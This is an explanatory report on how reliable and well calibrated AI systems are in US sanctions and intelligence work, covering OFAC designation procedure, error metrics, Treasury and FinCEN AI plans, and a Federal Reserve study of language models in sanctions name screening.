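# Reliability and calibration of AI in government sanctions and intelligence analysis

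## What do sanctions and intelligence officials decide, and what would make an AI system reliable?

Economic sanctions are restrictions that a government puts on trade and finance with foreign states, companies or people, usually to change their behaviour or cut off their money. In the United States, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers sanctions and publishes the lists of targets. The main list is the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List (SDN List). Formally placing a person, company, ship or bank under sanctions is called designation. Much of the information behind designations comes from intelligence analysts, who collect and weigh reports about foreign actors and pass their judgements to the officials who decide.

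Governments have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) in this work to find targets, trace hidden money, draft intelligence reports and defend their own networks. Some systems score names or transactions statistically. Others are large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that answer questions and draft documents. AI is attractive partly because the volume of sanctions has grown. The US Treasury's *Treasury Begins Sanctions Modernization Effort by Removing Outdated Entries* reports 880 new listings in 2017 and more than 3,000 in 2024, and banks have to look for every new name. It is hard to establish whether the systems are reliable, partly because much of the work is secret and partly because officials at different stages are answering different questions.

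### From raw data to a blocked payment

Larkmoor Trading is a hypothetical company that its owner registered in Dubai eighteen months ago. It has no website, shares an address with eleven other firms, and has received $40 million from a Hong Kong company for "general goods". Iranian oil is under US sanctions, and Larkmoor may be moving money from its sale.

When dollars pass through an American bank, the bank's compliance staff are the first to decide whether a transaction is suspicious enough to report. If they think it is, they file a Suspicious Activity Report, without having to prove anything, with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects such reports. FinCEN's *Iranian Shadow Banking* (2025) draws on reports that tied transactions in 2024 to the front companies, banks and money changers through which Iran moves funds abroad. FinCEN's analysts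 kept transactions of $500,000 or more and dropped those whose link to Iran they could not corroborate. That left 2,027 transactions worth about $9 billion, with 166 companies responsible for 95 percent of the activity.

More than half of the money, about $5 billion, went through what FinCEN calls "likely shell companies". The label covers firms that show several signs of existing only on paper, such as a shared address, little or no internet presence and no verifiable business. FinCEN has not confirmed that they are shells. Larkmoor shows all of these signs, and many honest trading firms in their second year presumably do too. FinCEN cautions that the same signs accompany other kinds of crime, that some counterparties may be unwitting, and that one bank report can include both legal and illegal payments. The data also include only activity that a bank noticed.

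Larkmoor's file now goes to an intelligence analyst, who tries to establish who controls the company and where its money comes from. At the Treasury, the Office of Intelligence and Analysis handles this. It receives, analyses, collates and circulates intelligence bearing on the department's work, according to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *OIA Does Not Have Artificial Intelligence Capabilities and Faces Barriers* (2025). Suppose the analyst adds shipping records and an informant's account that Larkmoor's owner takes instructions from an exchange house in Tehran. The analyst then writes that Larkmoor is "likely" acting for the exchange house, choosing the word from an official scale of probability terms. The analyst separately states an analytic confidence, a rating of how sound the basis for the judgement is. A judgement can be "very likely" and still deserve low confidence if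 it rests on a single informant.

The US Treasury's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report* for fiscal year 2027 counts 911 pieces of finished intelligence in fiscal 2025, up from 321 in fiscal 2021.

For the evidence file, sanctions investigators in OFAC's Office of Global Targeting ask a legal question, whether there is "reason to believe" that Larkmoor meets the criteria in an executive order or statute. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *TFI's Ukraine-/Russia-related Sanctions Program Complied With Requirements But Designation Decision Records Were* (2024) describes the procedure as auditors observed it between 2018 and 2020. The investigators assemble a target package centred on an evidentiary memorandum, which sets out the case with supporting exhibits. OFAC uses the memorandum to test the basis for the designation internally and, if necessary,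 to defend it in court.

The criteria can be broad. The US Treasury's *Economic Fury Targets Networks Generating Billions for Iran's Terrorist Regime* announced in May 2026 that OFAC had designated Amin Exchange, an Iranian exchange house, and eight front companies in China, Hong Kong and the United Arab Emirates. The legal ground for designating the front companies was that they operated in the financial sector of the Iranian economy. By that standard, an investigator does not need to trace any particular barrel of oil to Larkmoor.

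The package then goes through OFAC's managers and lawyers, typically on to the Departments of Justice and State, and to other agencies where appropriate. OFAC's director or, in certain cases, the Treasury Secretary signs. Officials consider policy as well as evidence. They discuss whether a designation would serve US aims and rate its likely impact as low, moderate or high, so a company can meet the criteria and still not be designated. The Treasury Office of Inspector General reviewed 81 decisions from 2017 and 2018, comprising 44 designations, 25 decisions not to designate, and 12 reconsiderations of existing listings. The count doesn't separate weak evidence from policy reasons, so the 25 can't be assumed to be suspects whom OFAC cleared.

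OFAC's standard of "reason to believe" has no percentage attached. The closest published measure is the test that judges apply if the target sues. Chief Judge James Boasberg set it out in *Diegelmann v. Yellen* (2024), a challenge brought in the US District Court for the District of Columbia by two German dealers in precious metals. OFAC needs "substantial evidence", which means more than a scintilla but possibly less than a preponderance, the usual civil standard that a claim be more likely true than not. The law therefore allows a designation on evidence that would lose an ordinary civil suit and falls far short of what a criminal conviction requires. Some of the evidence may be classified, and the judge reads it but the target does not. Boasberg upheld the designations while granting that the unclassified evidence was "not overwhelming". An appeals court affirmed in July 2026 in *Diegelmann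 v. Bessent*, in an opinion by Katsas (2026).

Under the substantial evidence test, a court decides whether the record can reasonably support OFAC's decision. Judges do not convert that test into odds, so there is no rule that OFAC may act at, say, 40 percent. An AI system could be wrong about a large share of the companies it proposes and still supply files that pass the test, so the law does not set a useful target for such a system.

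Once Larkmoor is on the SDN List, American banks must freeze its property. They screen payments to check whether a party is the listed company, and software does the first pass. In guidance it rewrote in September 2026, OFAC tells banks to compare the whole list entry, including aliases, registration numbers and addresses, with everything they know about the customer. It warns that many alerts are false positives and that an address match alone may be weak evidence, because several businesses can share an address. If the bank confirms the match and no licence or exemption applies, it moves the money into a blocked, interest-bearing account. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reporting, Procedures and Penalties Regulations* (1997), as amended, the bank must report to OFAC within ten business days and keep its records for at least ten years.

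Banks must do more than compare names, because any company owned 50 percent or more by blocked persons, directly or indirectly, is itself blocked even if no list names it. OFAC can also impose civil penalties on a strict liability basis, so a bank can owe a fine for a payment it processed in good faith. Foreign banks face secondary sanctions, which are penalties on foreign parties for dealing with a sanctioned target. These rules give banks a reason to stop too many payments rather than too few.

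### Counting errors

If Larkmoor really sells floor tiles, a system that flags it has produced a false positive. If Larkmoor does move oil money and the system passes over it, that is a false negative. The harm from these errors depends on the stage. A false positive among bank reports wastes an analyst's afternoon, whereas one that reaches designation freezes a company's assets.

A screening error is also different from a designation error. If a bank stopped a payment to Larkmore Trading, a hypothetical blameless firm in Leeds, the screening would be wrong even if OFAC was right about the company in Dubai. A bank's software could also match the Dubai company perfectly when OFAC was wrong to designate it. A vendor's claim that its product is 99 percent accurate at screening is therefore not evidence that the people on the list belong there.

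Percentages of this kind mislead for another reason, which is the base rate: the share of all cases that really are what the system is looking for. Say that a system examines 100,000 trading companies, of which 100 move oil money for Iran, a base rate of one in a thousand. It catches 90 percent of the guilty and wrongly flags only 1 percent of the innocent. (The figures are invented, and generous.)

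| | Moving oil money | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Recall, also called the detection rate, is the share of real cases that the system flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90 percent. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are correct, here 90 out of 1,089, or about 8 percent. The other 999 flagged companies are innocent. The system's accuracy, the share of all companies it classifies correctly, is still 99 percent (98,991 out of 100,000). A program that flagged no companies would have a higher accuracy, 99.9 percent.

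If the same system is run on a list that analysts have already narrowed to 1,000 companies, including the same 100 guilty ones, it flags 90 of the guilty and 9 of the 900 innocent. Precision rises to 91 percent without any change in the software. In practice the gain would be smaller, because the innocent companies that survive a first filter are those that look most like front companies. Still, a precision figure means little without the base rate of the pool that produced it. If operators require a higher score before the system flags a company, precision normally rises and recall falls.

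Every cell in the table depends on knowing which companies are guilty. The established facts that a tester uses to mark a system's answers are called ground truth, and they are scarce in sanctions work. The obvious substitute is the SDN List, but the list itself has defects. In May 2026 OFAC removed 76 outdated entries, including dead people and scrapped ships. The US Treasury's *Treasury Announces Second Round of Sanctions Removals, Updates in Modernization Initiative* reports that in July OFAC removed another 84 individuals and entities and resolved 18 sets of duplicates. Some of the old entries had too little identifying information for effective screening.

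A deeper difficulty is that a designation records a decision officials made on evidence the public mostly cannot see. The closest real counterpart to Larkmoor's case is Kamaluddin Nabizada's. OFAC designated him in May 2022 for helping to arrange oil sales for the Qods Force, the foreign-operations arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The press release also mentioned his former management of a company, a diplomatic post in Moscow and a corruption scheme at Kabul Bank. Nabizada disputed these statements. OFAC answered that it had based the designation on the oil dealings and not on any of the disputed statements, according to the court's opinion in *Nabizada v. Blinken* (2026), reproduced by Law.co. The judge found substantial evidence of the oil dealings in the classified record and upheld the decision. A researcher who built an answer key from the press release would have graded an AI system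 against statements OFAC did not rely on.

When a federal appeals court reviewed designations under a different statute, the one for foreign terrorist organisations, it declined to give the usual statement of facts. It wrote that what followed "may or may not be facts", in an opinion available on FindLaw. The US Treasury reports that 99 percent of designations in fiscal 2025 were "released on time to the public without errors". As worded, that figure measures publication and doesn't show how many of the targets OFAC chose correctly.

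### Calibration

The system described so far gives only yes-or-no answers. Analysts and many AI systems also give a level of confidence, which can be right or wrong regardless of whether the answer is correct. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If someone is well calibrated, about 80 percent of the claims they make with 80 percent confidence come true.

Suppose an analyst judges that each of ten companies is 80 percent likely to be a front for Iran, and six of them are. The usual measure of such judgements is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim was true and 0 if false. A lower score is better, and zero is perfect. The gap is 0.2 for each of the six true claims, which squares to 0.04, and 0.8 for each of the four false ones, which squares to 0.64.

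(6 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.64) ÷ 10 = 0.28

Had the analyst said 60 percent every time, the gaps would have been 0.4 and 0.6.

(6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) ÷ 10 = 0.24

Accuracy is the same whether the analyst says 80 or 60 percent, because either way the analyst calls all ten companies fronts and is right about six. The 0.04 difference in score comes entirely from overconfidence and equals the square of the gap between 80 and 60 percent. Someone who knew nothing and said 50 percent every time would have scored 0.25, better than the analyst who said 80. An official who reads the 80 percent estimates expects two of the ten companies to be innocent, but four are.

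Good calibration is not enough, however. The analyst who says 60 percent about everything is perfectly calibrated here but doesn't help anyone decide which company to pursue. Suppose a colleague assigns 80 percent to five of the same ten, of which four prove true, and 40 percent to the other five, of which two do. She is just as well calibrated, but her Brier score is lower, at 0.20, because she has partly separated the guilty from the innocent.

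Ten cases are also too few to judge calibration. An analyst whose 80 percent claims come true 80 percent of the time in the long run will still see six or fewer out of ten come true about one time in eight, by chance. Sixty or fewer out of a hundred would be very unlikely. Assessing calibration therefore requires many judgements with checked outcomes.

The score a tool displays may not be a probability. OFAC's *Sanctions List Search*, the free tool for looking up names, has a slider that sets what OFAC calls a "confidence rating". The rating controls how closely the spelling of a listed name must match the one the user typed, and OFAC recommends no particular setting. "Larkmore" would score high against "Larkmoor" whether or not the two firms were connected, so a score of 90 does not mean a 90 percent chance that they are the same company, though users could easily read it that way.

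### Four kinds of task

An AI system might handle any part of Larkmoor's case, and a single language model might handle all of it. The parts differ in what counts as a mistake and in when anyone discovers it, so a good record on one part is weak evidence of reliability on another.

**Matching records.** The bank's screening is an example of entity resolution, which means deciding whether two records refer to the same person, company or ship. The correct answer already exists, and a registration number or passport often settles it within hours or days. A bank can therefore measure precision by counting how many of its alerts turned out to be real. Recall is harder to measure because a payment that slipped through leaves no alert to check. Banks also now get less help from OFAC in establishing whether a match is real. In *I just received an interdiction "alert." What do I do?* (2015), OFAC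 advised banks to talk to it before blocking on anything short of an exact match, unless they had other information that the hit was a target. The 2026 guidance states that OFAC does not confirm matches or false positives.

**Finding hidden links.** Whether Larkmoor works for the exchange house in Tehran is also already a fact, but people are trying to hide it. The truth may come out years later, through seized ledgers or a defector, or never. An OFAC designation is only weak confirmation. FinCEN points to a Hong Kong oil company that sent nearly $300 million to a likely shell company in 2024 and that OFAC later designated as an Iranian front. This is encouraging for FinCEN's method, but if OFAC relied on the same bank reports, the two findings are not independent. An AI system trained on past designations would also learn any mistakes in them. Recall is even harder to measure, because nobody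 knows how many front companies remain undiscovered. A tester can at most measure how many of the known ones a system finds.

**Forecasting events.** Some questions are about the future, such as whether Larkmoor's payments will stop within six months of its designation. Calibration and the Brier score are most useful for these questions, because the outcome will be known by a set date if the question is precise enough to settle. But official action can interfere with the test. If a system predicts that Larkmoor will move $50 million next quarter and OFAC then freezes its accounts, the prediction will fail, but that doesn't show it was a bad forecast. Nor can anyone observe what would have happened without the sanction, which is what a minister considering one most wants to know.

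**Drafting and summarising text.** When a language model condenses two hundred pages of bank reports into a draft memorandum, a reviewer can immediately check each sentence against those pages. The typical error is fabrication, often called hallucination, in which the model presents a false statement as fact. Omissions are harder to catch, because the reviewer has to know the whole source to see what is missing. Because there is no single correct summary, "percent correct" depends on who is marking and by what rules. A draft can also match its sources and still be false, if the informant in Larkmoor's file was lying. The smallest errors may matter most. FinCEN chooses the words "likely shell company" carefully, and a draft that omits "likely" presents a suspicion as a finding to the OFAC lawyers who read it next.

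## How do governments use AI in sanctions and financial statecraft?

The Treasury Office of Inspector General reported in April 2025 that Treasury's Office of Intelligence and Analysis, which would analyse Larkmoor's file, had not developed, acquired or adopted any AI capability. The audit covered June 2023 to April 2024, so the finding was about a year old when it was published. It applies only to that office, not to OFAC, FinCEN or the rest of the department.

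Congress had required the audit in a defence law of December 2022, which told intelligence agencies to identify useful AI and adopt it quickly. Officials in the office said the main obstacle was money. For the 2025 budget, they had sought funds to explore AI, but the Treasury left the item out of its request. They were also waiting for the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the US intelligence agencies, to issue the guidelines the law called for. The office needed staff who could evaluate AI code, and its computers could not support AI until it finished moving to a secure cloud service, which officials expected in the first three months of 2025.

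The auditors added purchasing authority to the list. Officials in the office thought the Director had resolved this issue in February 2024 by allowing intelligence agencies to sign research and prototype deals outside the ordinary federal purchasing rules. The auditors disagreed because the Treasury had not yet drafted its own rules for such deals. The office also submitted its report to Congress on its AI efforts 33 days late, after the acting chief information officer learned on the due date that he was supposed to write all of it.

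The auditors expected such a small office to adopt AI later than others and perhaps to rely on the work of larger intelligence agencies. An analyst there could therefore receive a report on Larkmoor that another agency had prepared with AI, even if the office used no AI itself.

### The Treasury's strategy

Five months after the audit, the department's chief AI officer wrote in *U.S. Department of the Treasury’s AI Strategy for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (Malik, 2025) that AI models help to identify suspicious patterns in large volumes of transactions, and that this strengthens the Treasury's ability to detect money laundering and sanctions evasion. She used the present tense, but the claim appears in a list of "current and planned" uses that does not separate the two. It is therefore unclear whether the Treasury was already using a model to look for sanctions evasion in September 2025 or only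 planned to.

Malik is more definite about general office tools. Employees in technology, operations, legal, procurement and policy jobs were already using a secure chat system in a limited pilot. A separate, more secure "sandbox" let bureaus experiment with data-intensive projects. In February 2026 the Treasury Department (2026) followed with a privacy assessment of ChatGPT Enterprise, the business version of OpenAI's chatbot. The Treasury must complete such an assessment before it buys a system that holds personal information about the public. The assessment therefore suggests interest in the product but does not show that sanctions investigators use it to draft memoranda.

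Amazon's cloud business, AWS, makes a stronger claim, though it has a commercial interest in doing so. In a profile of Malik, AWS wrote that the Office of Terrorism and Financial Intelligence, the arm of the Treasury that includes OFAC, "is expanding its use of advanced AI tools". The stated purpose is to find suspicious financial patterns and terrorist financing. This claim is consistent with the strategy but too general to show that OFAC's own investigators have such a tool.

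### From OASIS to STARS

OFAC's investigators keep their cases in OASIS, the OFAC Administrative System for Investigations and Sanctions. It stores correspondence and unclassified casework, with separate modules for groups such as licensing, enforcement and the Office of Global Targeting. It also receives banks' reports of blocked and rejected payments. If OFAC designated Larkmoor, staff would enter the company's details in another module, and OASIS would use them to generate the published sanctions list.

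The Treasury Department's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Impact Assessment* (2026) for OFAC's systems has five boxes for different kinds of AI and related methods. One covers any system that operates "in whole or in part using AI", and another covers attempts to predict crime, including purely statistical ones. In January 2026, OFAC ticked "None of the above". It gave the same answer in the updated assessment on 25 March.

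These two forms are the most direct public evidence about OFAC's software. They describe OFAC's staff as doing the targeting themselves, from picking the target to assembling the evidence. The public name-search tool does not count as AI by this standard either.

OFAC's answer covers only the systems named on the form, however, and OASIS holds only unclassified casework. The answer would not cover an investigator who worked on a classified network or asked a chatbot to summarise a bank report. It is also self-reported.

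OASIS is nearing the end of its useful life, and in April 2025 OFAC began work on a replacement called STARS. STARS is a "low-code" platform, so developers assemble much of it from ready-made parts instead of writing it from scratch. In its budget request for fiscal 2027, the US Treasury asked for $3.719 million in new annual funding to speed up a three-year plan for the system. STARS is meant to handle both classified and unclassified cases, connect to data analytics and include "AI-enabled workflows".

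The Treasury does not explain what the AI in those workflows would do. The AI might sort incoming licence applications, where a mistake would delay an applicant by a few days, or it might propose Larkmoor as a sanctions target. These uses would need very different tests.

The Treasury also promises that STARS will "improve the accuracy and speed of sanctions targeting". OFAC can easily check speed by counting the days between opening a case and signing a designation. To check accuracy, it would have to define an accurate designation and establish how often it achieved one under OASIS. The budget request does neither, and the Treasury's published figure for error-free designations concerns their release to the public. Later removals from the list would not reliably measure error, since OFAC also removes outdated entries. Without a baseline for accuracy, the Treasury could not show that STARS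 had improved it.

The Treasury justifies the new system, STARS, on the grounds that the annual rate of new sanctions has risen more than 1,000 percent since the attacks of September 2001. Yet the request for STARS adds no staff. If the software helps investigators produce more target packages, lawyers and managers will have less time for each one unless the software saves them time too.

### FinCEN's search tools

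The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) received nearly 29 million filings in fiscal 2025 under the Bank Secrecy Act, which requires banks to report suspicious activity and certain other transactions. That is too many for a staff of a few hundred to read. In its 2027 budget request, the Treasury asked for $6 million and four more employees for FinCEN to expand the use of AI and advanced analytics in detecting, analysing and sharing financial intelligence.

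FinCEN planned to have the computing infrastructure ready by March 2026. Its first application, FinChat, was due between April and June and would let FinCEN's staff query the bank reports and other data. A second tool, for users outside the bureau, was due between July and September. It would add semantic search to the narratives in Suspicious Activity Reports, where banks explain their suspicions. Semantic search looks for similar meaning instead of identical words, so a search for "no physical office" could find a report in which a bank had written that Larkmoor's address was a mailbox.

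Those dates have passed, but they were targets, and a target date is not evidence of a release.

The two tools would probably fail in different ways. A search tool returns a list of reports that the user can read, so if it ranks an irrelevant report first, the user loses a few minutes. FinChat would give an answer. If it missed the one report that mentioned Larkmoor, it might answer that no bank had reported the company, and an analyst would have no obvious reason to doubt that. This is an inference from how such systems generally work, and FinCEN may have built in safeguards, such as links from each answer to the underlying reports.

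The Treasury described FinChat's answers as "accurate" before the tool existed, so the word expressed a design goal. FinCEN said it would assess the effectiveness of its AI tools during the rest of fiscal 2026 and into 2027. Its current performance measures would not help much. They include a survey of users' satisfaction with the search system, which fell from 81 percent in fiscal 2023 to 74 percent in fiscal 2024, when FinCEN moved to a new system. Another survey asks law enforcement agencies and regulators whether the data led them to detect or deter illicit activity, and 89 percent said it did in 2024. Both surveys record opinions, and a user may be satisfied with a fluent answer that omits an important report.

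The budget document gives one count of what followed when FinCEN used technology to pick targets. The bureau used what it calls "cutting edge technology", which may not have been AI, to single out more than 100 money-services businesses (firms that exchange or transmit money) along the border with Mexico. The operation led to six notices of investigation, dozens of referrals to the tax agency for examination and more than 50 letters about compliance. Six notices from 100 businesses do not mean 6 percent precision, because an investigation may clear a firm, a referral may uncover a violation, and the outcomes of both are missing.

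The data have since become less dependable. *Treasury's financial crimes bureau takes systems offline after hack* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 25 November that FinCEN had shut down systems and given affected financial institutions more time to file reports. The bureau had not disclosed what information the attackers may have seen. While reports arrive late, any tool that relies on them will give incomplete answers, no matter how good its model is.

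### What the public inventory can show

US federal agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, "with limited exceptions", under the *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026). The Treasury released its latest inventory in January 2026. It has 129 entries, up from 54 in the 2024 inventory, according to FedScoop's *IRS ramps up AI use amid staff cuts, Treasury inventory shows*. The IRS accounts for 61 of them and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, for 26.

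That leaves 42 entries for the rest of the department. FedScoop's account mentions no use in sanctions work, but it focuses on the tax agency, so some of the 42 could belong to OFAC or FinCEN. The total is also a poor guide to how much AI the Treasury runs, because it includes tools that staff have not yet deployed, such as one for routing scanned mail from taxpayers.

An office's absence from the inventory would be weak evidence that it doesn't use AI. The Treasury Department's *Treasury Compliance Plan* leaves each bureau to identify its own uses, under central oversight, and describes the resulting inventory as "regularly audited", but the public version covers only unclassified uses. *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a commentary by the National Taxpayers Union, an American taxpayers' group, asks the Treasury to explain how it decides what to publish and what to keep classified. It also notes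 that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, advised the tax agency to make clear to its staff that they must report every unclassified use, which suggests that reporting was incomplete.

### Did AI choose targets in the Iran campaigns?

In 2026 the Treasury ran two large sanctions campaigns against Iran, at a pace that raises the question of whether it used AI. During the first, Economic Fury, OFAC announced ten rounds of sanctions in the five weeks from 15 April to 19 May, going by the dates in the law firm Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026). One round in May covered 12 individuals and entities, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Recent news from Treasury’s Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026).

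The second campaign, Economic Outcast, began on 24 August with sanctions on nearly 60 companies, people and ships. Axios' *Bessent unveils sanctions designed to cripple Iran* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also widened secondary sanctions to digital assets, technology, gold, aviation and shipping.

There is no known official statement that AI helped choose targets in either campaign. The Treasury tends to publicize its methods. It called its clean-up of the sanctions list in July "data-driven" and credited "cutting edge technology" for the operation on the Mexican border, so one might expect it to have publicized AI that found Iranian front companies. But officials have good reason not to tell sanctions evaders how they were caught, so the silence is only weak evidence that AI played no part.

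The speed of the campaigns also does not settle whether OFAC used AI to choose targets. OFAC stated on 25 March that its main systems contained no AI, three weeks before the first of the ten rounds on Steptoe's list. It could have installed a targeting model in between, but that is unlikely. Investigators may have prepared packages months ahead, and the legal criteria are broad enough that OFAC could designate front companies for operating in Iran's financial sector.

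Some of the targets were also easy to find. In September, OFAC sanctioned 36 targets in an action aimed at all of Iran's remaining airlines, according to the Treasury Department's *Treasury Grounds Iranian Airlines with Sweeping Sanctions Action*. Airlines fly their routes in aircraft marked with their names, so anyone with an aviation register could draw up most of the list.

Other rounds of sanctions required more investigation. In October OFAC targeted the rest of Iran's "shadow fleet", the ageing tankers that carry its oil, according to the Treasury Department's *Operation Economic Outcast Neutralizes Iranian Regime’s Remaining Shadow Fleet Network*. In November it targeted middlemen, and the Treasury Department's *Operation Economic Outcast Disrupts Iran’s Global Shadow Banking Networks* lists more than two dozen exchange houses, front companies and key personnel. FinCEN meanwhile acted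 to cut off MEXC Global, a cryptocurrency exchange, from the US financial system. It estimated that at least $16 billion in illicit finance had passed through the exchange, according to the Treasury Department's *Operation Economic Outcast Severs MEXC Global’s Access to the U.S. Financial System*.

Companies like Larkmoor would appear in the November rounds. In such cases, software that traces payments and ownership would help most, and a wrong link would be hardest to notice.

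AI could also have contributed without anyone at OFAC using it, so a truthful statement that OFAC's systems contain no AI would not rule out its involvement. A bank's monitoring software might flag a payment, the bank might report it to FinCEN, and an investigator might later cite the report. Another intelligence agency might have used a model to find the company and passed on only its name. In either case, the file that reached OFAC's lawyers might not show that a machine had made the first selection.

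### Other governments

Published uses of AI outside the United States are mostly in bank supervision and financial intelligence. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises banks, reported in 2023 that it had tested firms' sanctions screening with artificial data. Its tool checks whether a bank's software raises an alert when it should, but is not used to decide who goes on the sanctions list.

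India's Financial Intelligence Unit, the counterpart of FinCEN, collects banks' reports through a system called FINnet 2.0. The Indian government says the system uses AI and machine learning to analyse them. The Australian counterpart, AUSTRAC, has worked with banks on FinTracer, an algorithm that uses encrypted queries to follow money through accounts at several banks, so the banks don't have to hand over all their customers' records. FinTracer does not learn from examples, so whether it counts as AI depends on the definition.

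A recital in the European Union's 2024 AI Act states that tools that financial intelligence units use for administrative analysis under anti-money-laundering law should not be classified as high-risk AI for law enforcement. High-risk systems must meet requirements on accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. A European counterpart of FinChat might therefore be exempt from the requirements that would produce evidence of how often it is wrong.

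| Government | System | Task | Status | Published accuracy figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Office of Intelligence and Analysis | Intelligence analysis | No AI in the period audited, to April 2024 | Not applicable |
| United States | OASIS | Managing sanctions cases and publishing lists | In use; no AI, according to OFAC in March 2026 | Not applicable |
| United States | STARS | Replacing OASIS, with "AI-enabled workflows" | Planned; development began in April 2025 | None known |
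| United States | Unnamed models in the Treasury's AI strategy | Detecting money laundering and sanctions evasion | "Current and planned", not separated | None known |
| United States | Treasury's secure chat system | General office work | Piloted in 2025 | None known |
| United States | FinChat | Answering FinCEN staff's questions from bank reports | Planned for April to June 2026 | None known |
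| United States | FinCEN's semantic search | Searching the narratives of suspicious activity reports | Planned for July to September 2026 | None known |
| United Kingdom | Financial Conduct Authority's testing tool | Testing banks' sanctions screening | In use in 2023 | None known |
| India | FINnet 2.0 | Analysing reports from banks | In use | None known |
| Australia | FinTracer | Tracing money across several banks | Developed with banks; current status unclear | None known |

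## How often do systems that look for sanctioned parties get it wrong?

No government is known to publish an accuracy figure for its own sanctions tools, so the best evidence comes from researchers who run similar software on public data. They know most about name matching, because sanctions lists are public and a researcher can misspell a listed name and see whether the software still finds it. Testing whether software can detect hidden owners or disguised tankers is much harder.

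### How software compares two names

A bank can't rely on exact matches, because a company's name may end in "Ltd" in one record and "Limited" in another. Banks often use fuzzy matching, which scores how similarly two names are spelled, usually from 0 to 100. The software raises an alert when the score passes a threshold the bank sets.

One common method, edit distance, counts how many letters must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one name into another. Turning "Larkmoor" into "Larkmore" takes two replacements in eight letters, so the names are 75 percent similar.

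Jaro-Winkler, another common method, counts the letters that two names share at roughly the same position. "Larkmoor" and "Larkmore" have eight letters each and share seven, all in the same order. The first part of the score averages three fractions: the share of letters matched in each name (7/8 for both) and the share of matched letters that are in the same order (7/7).

(7/8 + 7/8 + 7/7) ÷ 3 = 0.917

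The second part raises the score for each opening letter the names share, up to four, by a tenth of the gap between the first part's score and 1. Both names start with "Lark", so the score rises to 0.95, or 95 out of 100. The other method gives the same two names 75. Allen and Hatfield (2025) note in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* that OFAC's public search tool uses both methods, along with one that compares sounds.

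Software that compares names by counting changed letters can score an innocent company higher than a sanctioned one. Suppose the sanctions list contains "Larkmoor Trading Ltd", a company in Dubai. The same company, written as "Larkmoor Trading Limited", is four insertions away and has an edit-distance score of 83. An innocent firm in Leeds, "Larkmore Trading Ltd", is two replacements away and scores 90. At a threshold of 85, the bank stops a payment to the Leeds firm but lets one to the sanctioned company through. If the software expands "Ltd" to "Limited" before comparing names, the Dubai company scores 100 and is caught, but the Leeds firm scores 92 and still triggers an alert.

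With a large language model, the user describes the task in ordinary words. Allen and Hatfield told the model to act as an "expert evaluator", showed it a few pairs that matched and a few that did not, and then gave it two new names. The model had to reply with only a whole number from 0 to 100. The user doesn't need to explain that "Ltd" means "Limited", because the model has learned that from its training text. It may also have learned facts about the world. Allen and Hatfield think the models have learned the basic street layout of many large cities, which would help with addresses.

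### The Federal Reserve study

Allen and Hatfield work at the Federal Reserve Board, though the views in the paper are their own. They took 260 names of organisations and 429 street addresses from OFAC's lists, 689 strings in all. They compared each string with itself, an altered version of itself, a confusingly similar but different string, and a plainly different one, which made 2,756 comparisons for each model. For example, "Havin Bank Limited" should match "Havin Bank Ltd" but not "Haven Banking Co." They tested a larger and a smaller model from each of four developers (Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and Amazon) against several fuzzy-matching methods at thresholds from 80 to 95.

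On average, the larger models produced 92 percent fewer false positives than the best fuzzy method and detected 11 percent more of the true matches. The smaller models detected about as many and cut false positives by 80 percent. The 11 percent is a relative gain, so if the fuzzy method caught 85 out of 100 true matches, the larger models would catch about 94.

The language models' advantage in detection depends on which fuzzy method they are compared with and whether the text has been cleaned. Their detection gain was 40 percent against the average fuzzy method on raw text. It fell to about 17 percent once Allen and Hatfield had standardised common abbreviations, and to 11 percent against the best fuzzy method. The larger models' advantage on false positives hardly changed. A bank could therefore get much of the improvement in detection by cleaning its text, but it can't easily recognise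 the firm in Leeds as a different company without a language model.

The price is speed. The larger models took about three minutes over 400 comparisons that the fuzzy methods finished in seven thousandths of a second. Allen and Hatfield therefore propose a tiered system:

1. If the two strings are identical, the software returns 100.
2. If not, it calculates a fuzzy score. Below 45 it returns 0, and above 98 it returns 100.
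3. Only the pairs in between go to a language model.

This cut the larger models' average time by 45 percent, to about a quarter of a second per pair, with almost identical accuracy. The researchers chose the limits of 45 and 98 after looking at results on the same cases, so a bank that copied them might lose some accuracy on its own customers. The bank might also save more time than the researchers did, because only a quarter of the study's pairs were plainly different, whereas nearly all of a bank's payments involve nobody who resembles a sanctioned party.

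### How far the result carries

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, helped write the altered names and the near misses. Allen and Hatfield excluded it from the main comparison and checked its output in small batches. But other language models may easily match the variations it generated to the original names, since they were trained on similar text. Clerks, bad scanners and people trying to avoid detection introduce other kinds of error.

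The researchers also made the task easier by keeping to ten countries whose names and addresses they felt able to check: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, New Zealand, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. The languages that contribute most to OFAC's lists are Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi, which are not the main languages of any of these countries. The researchers left out personal names too, because so many of those on OFAC's lists are transliterated from other alphabets.

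Its answer key was also based on spelling, so a name identical to a listed name counted as a match. A bank may encounter two unrelated companies with exactly the same name, and comparing spellings cannot tell them apart.

Each model had to give its confidence, with 100 meaning complete certainty. Allen and Hatfield did not test whether these scores are calibrated, so a score of 90 may not mean a 90 percent chance. The scores clustered at the ends of the scale, mostly below 10 for the near misses and above 90 for the altered matches. This makes the choice of threshold less important, but it also means that the scores give little indication of which answers are wrong.

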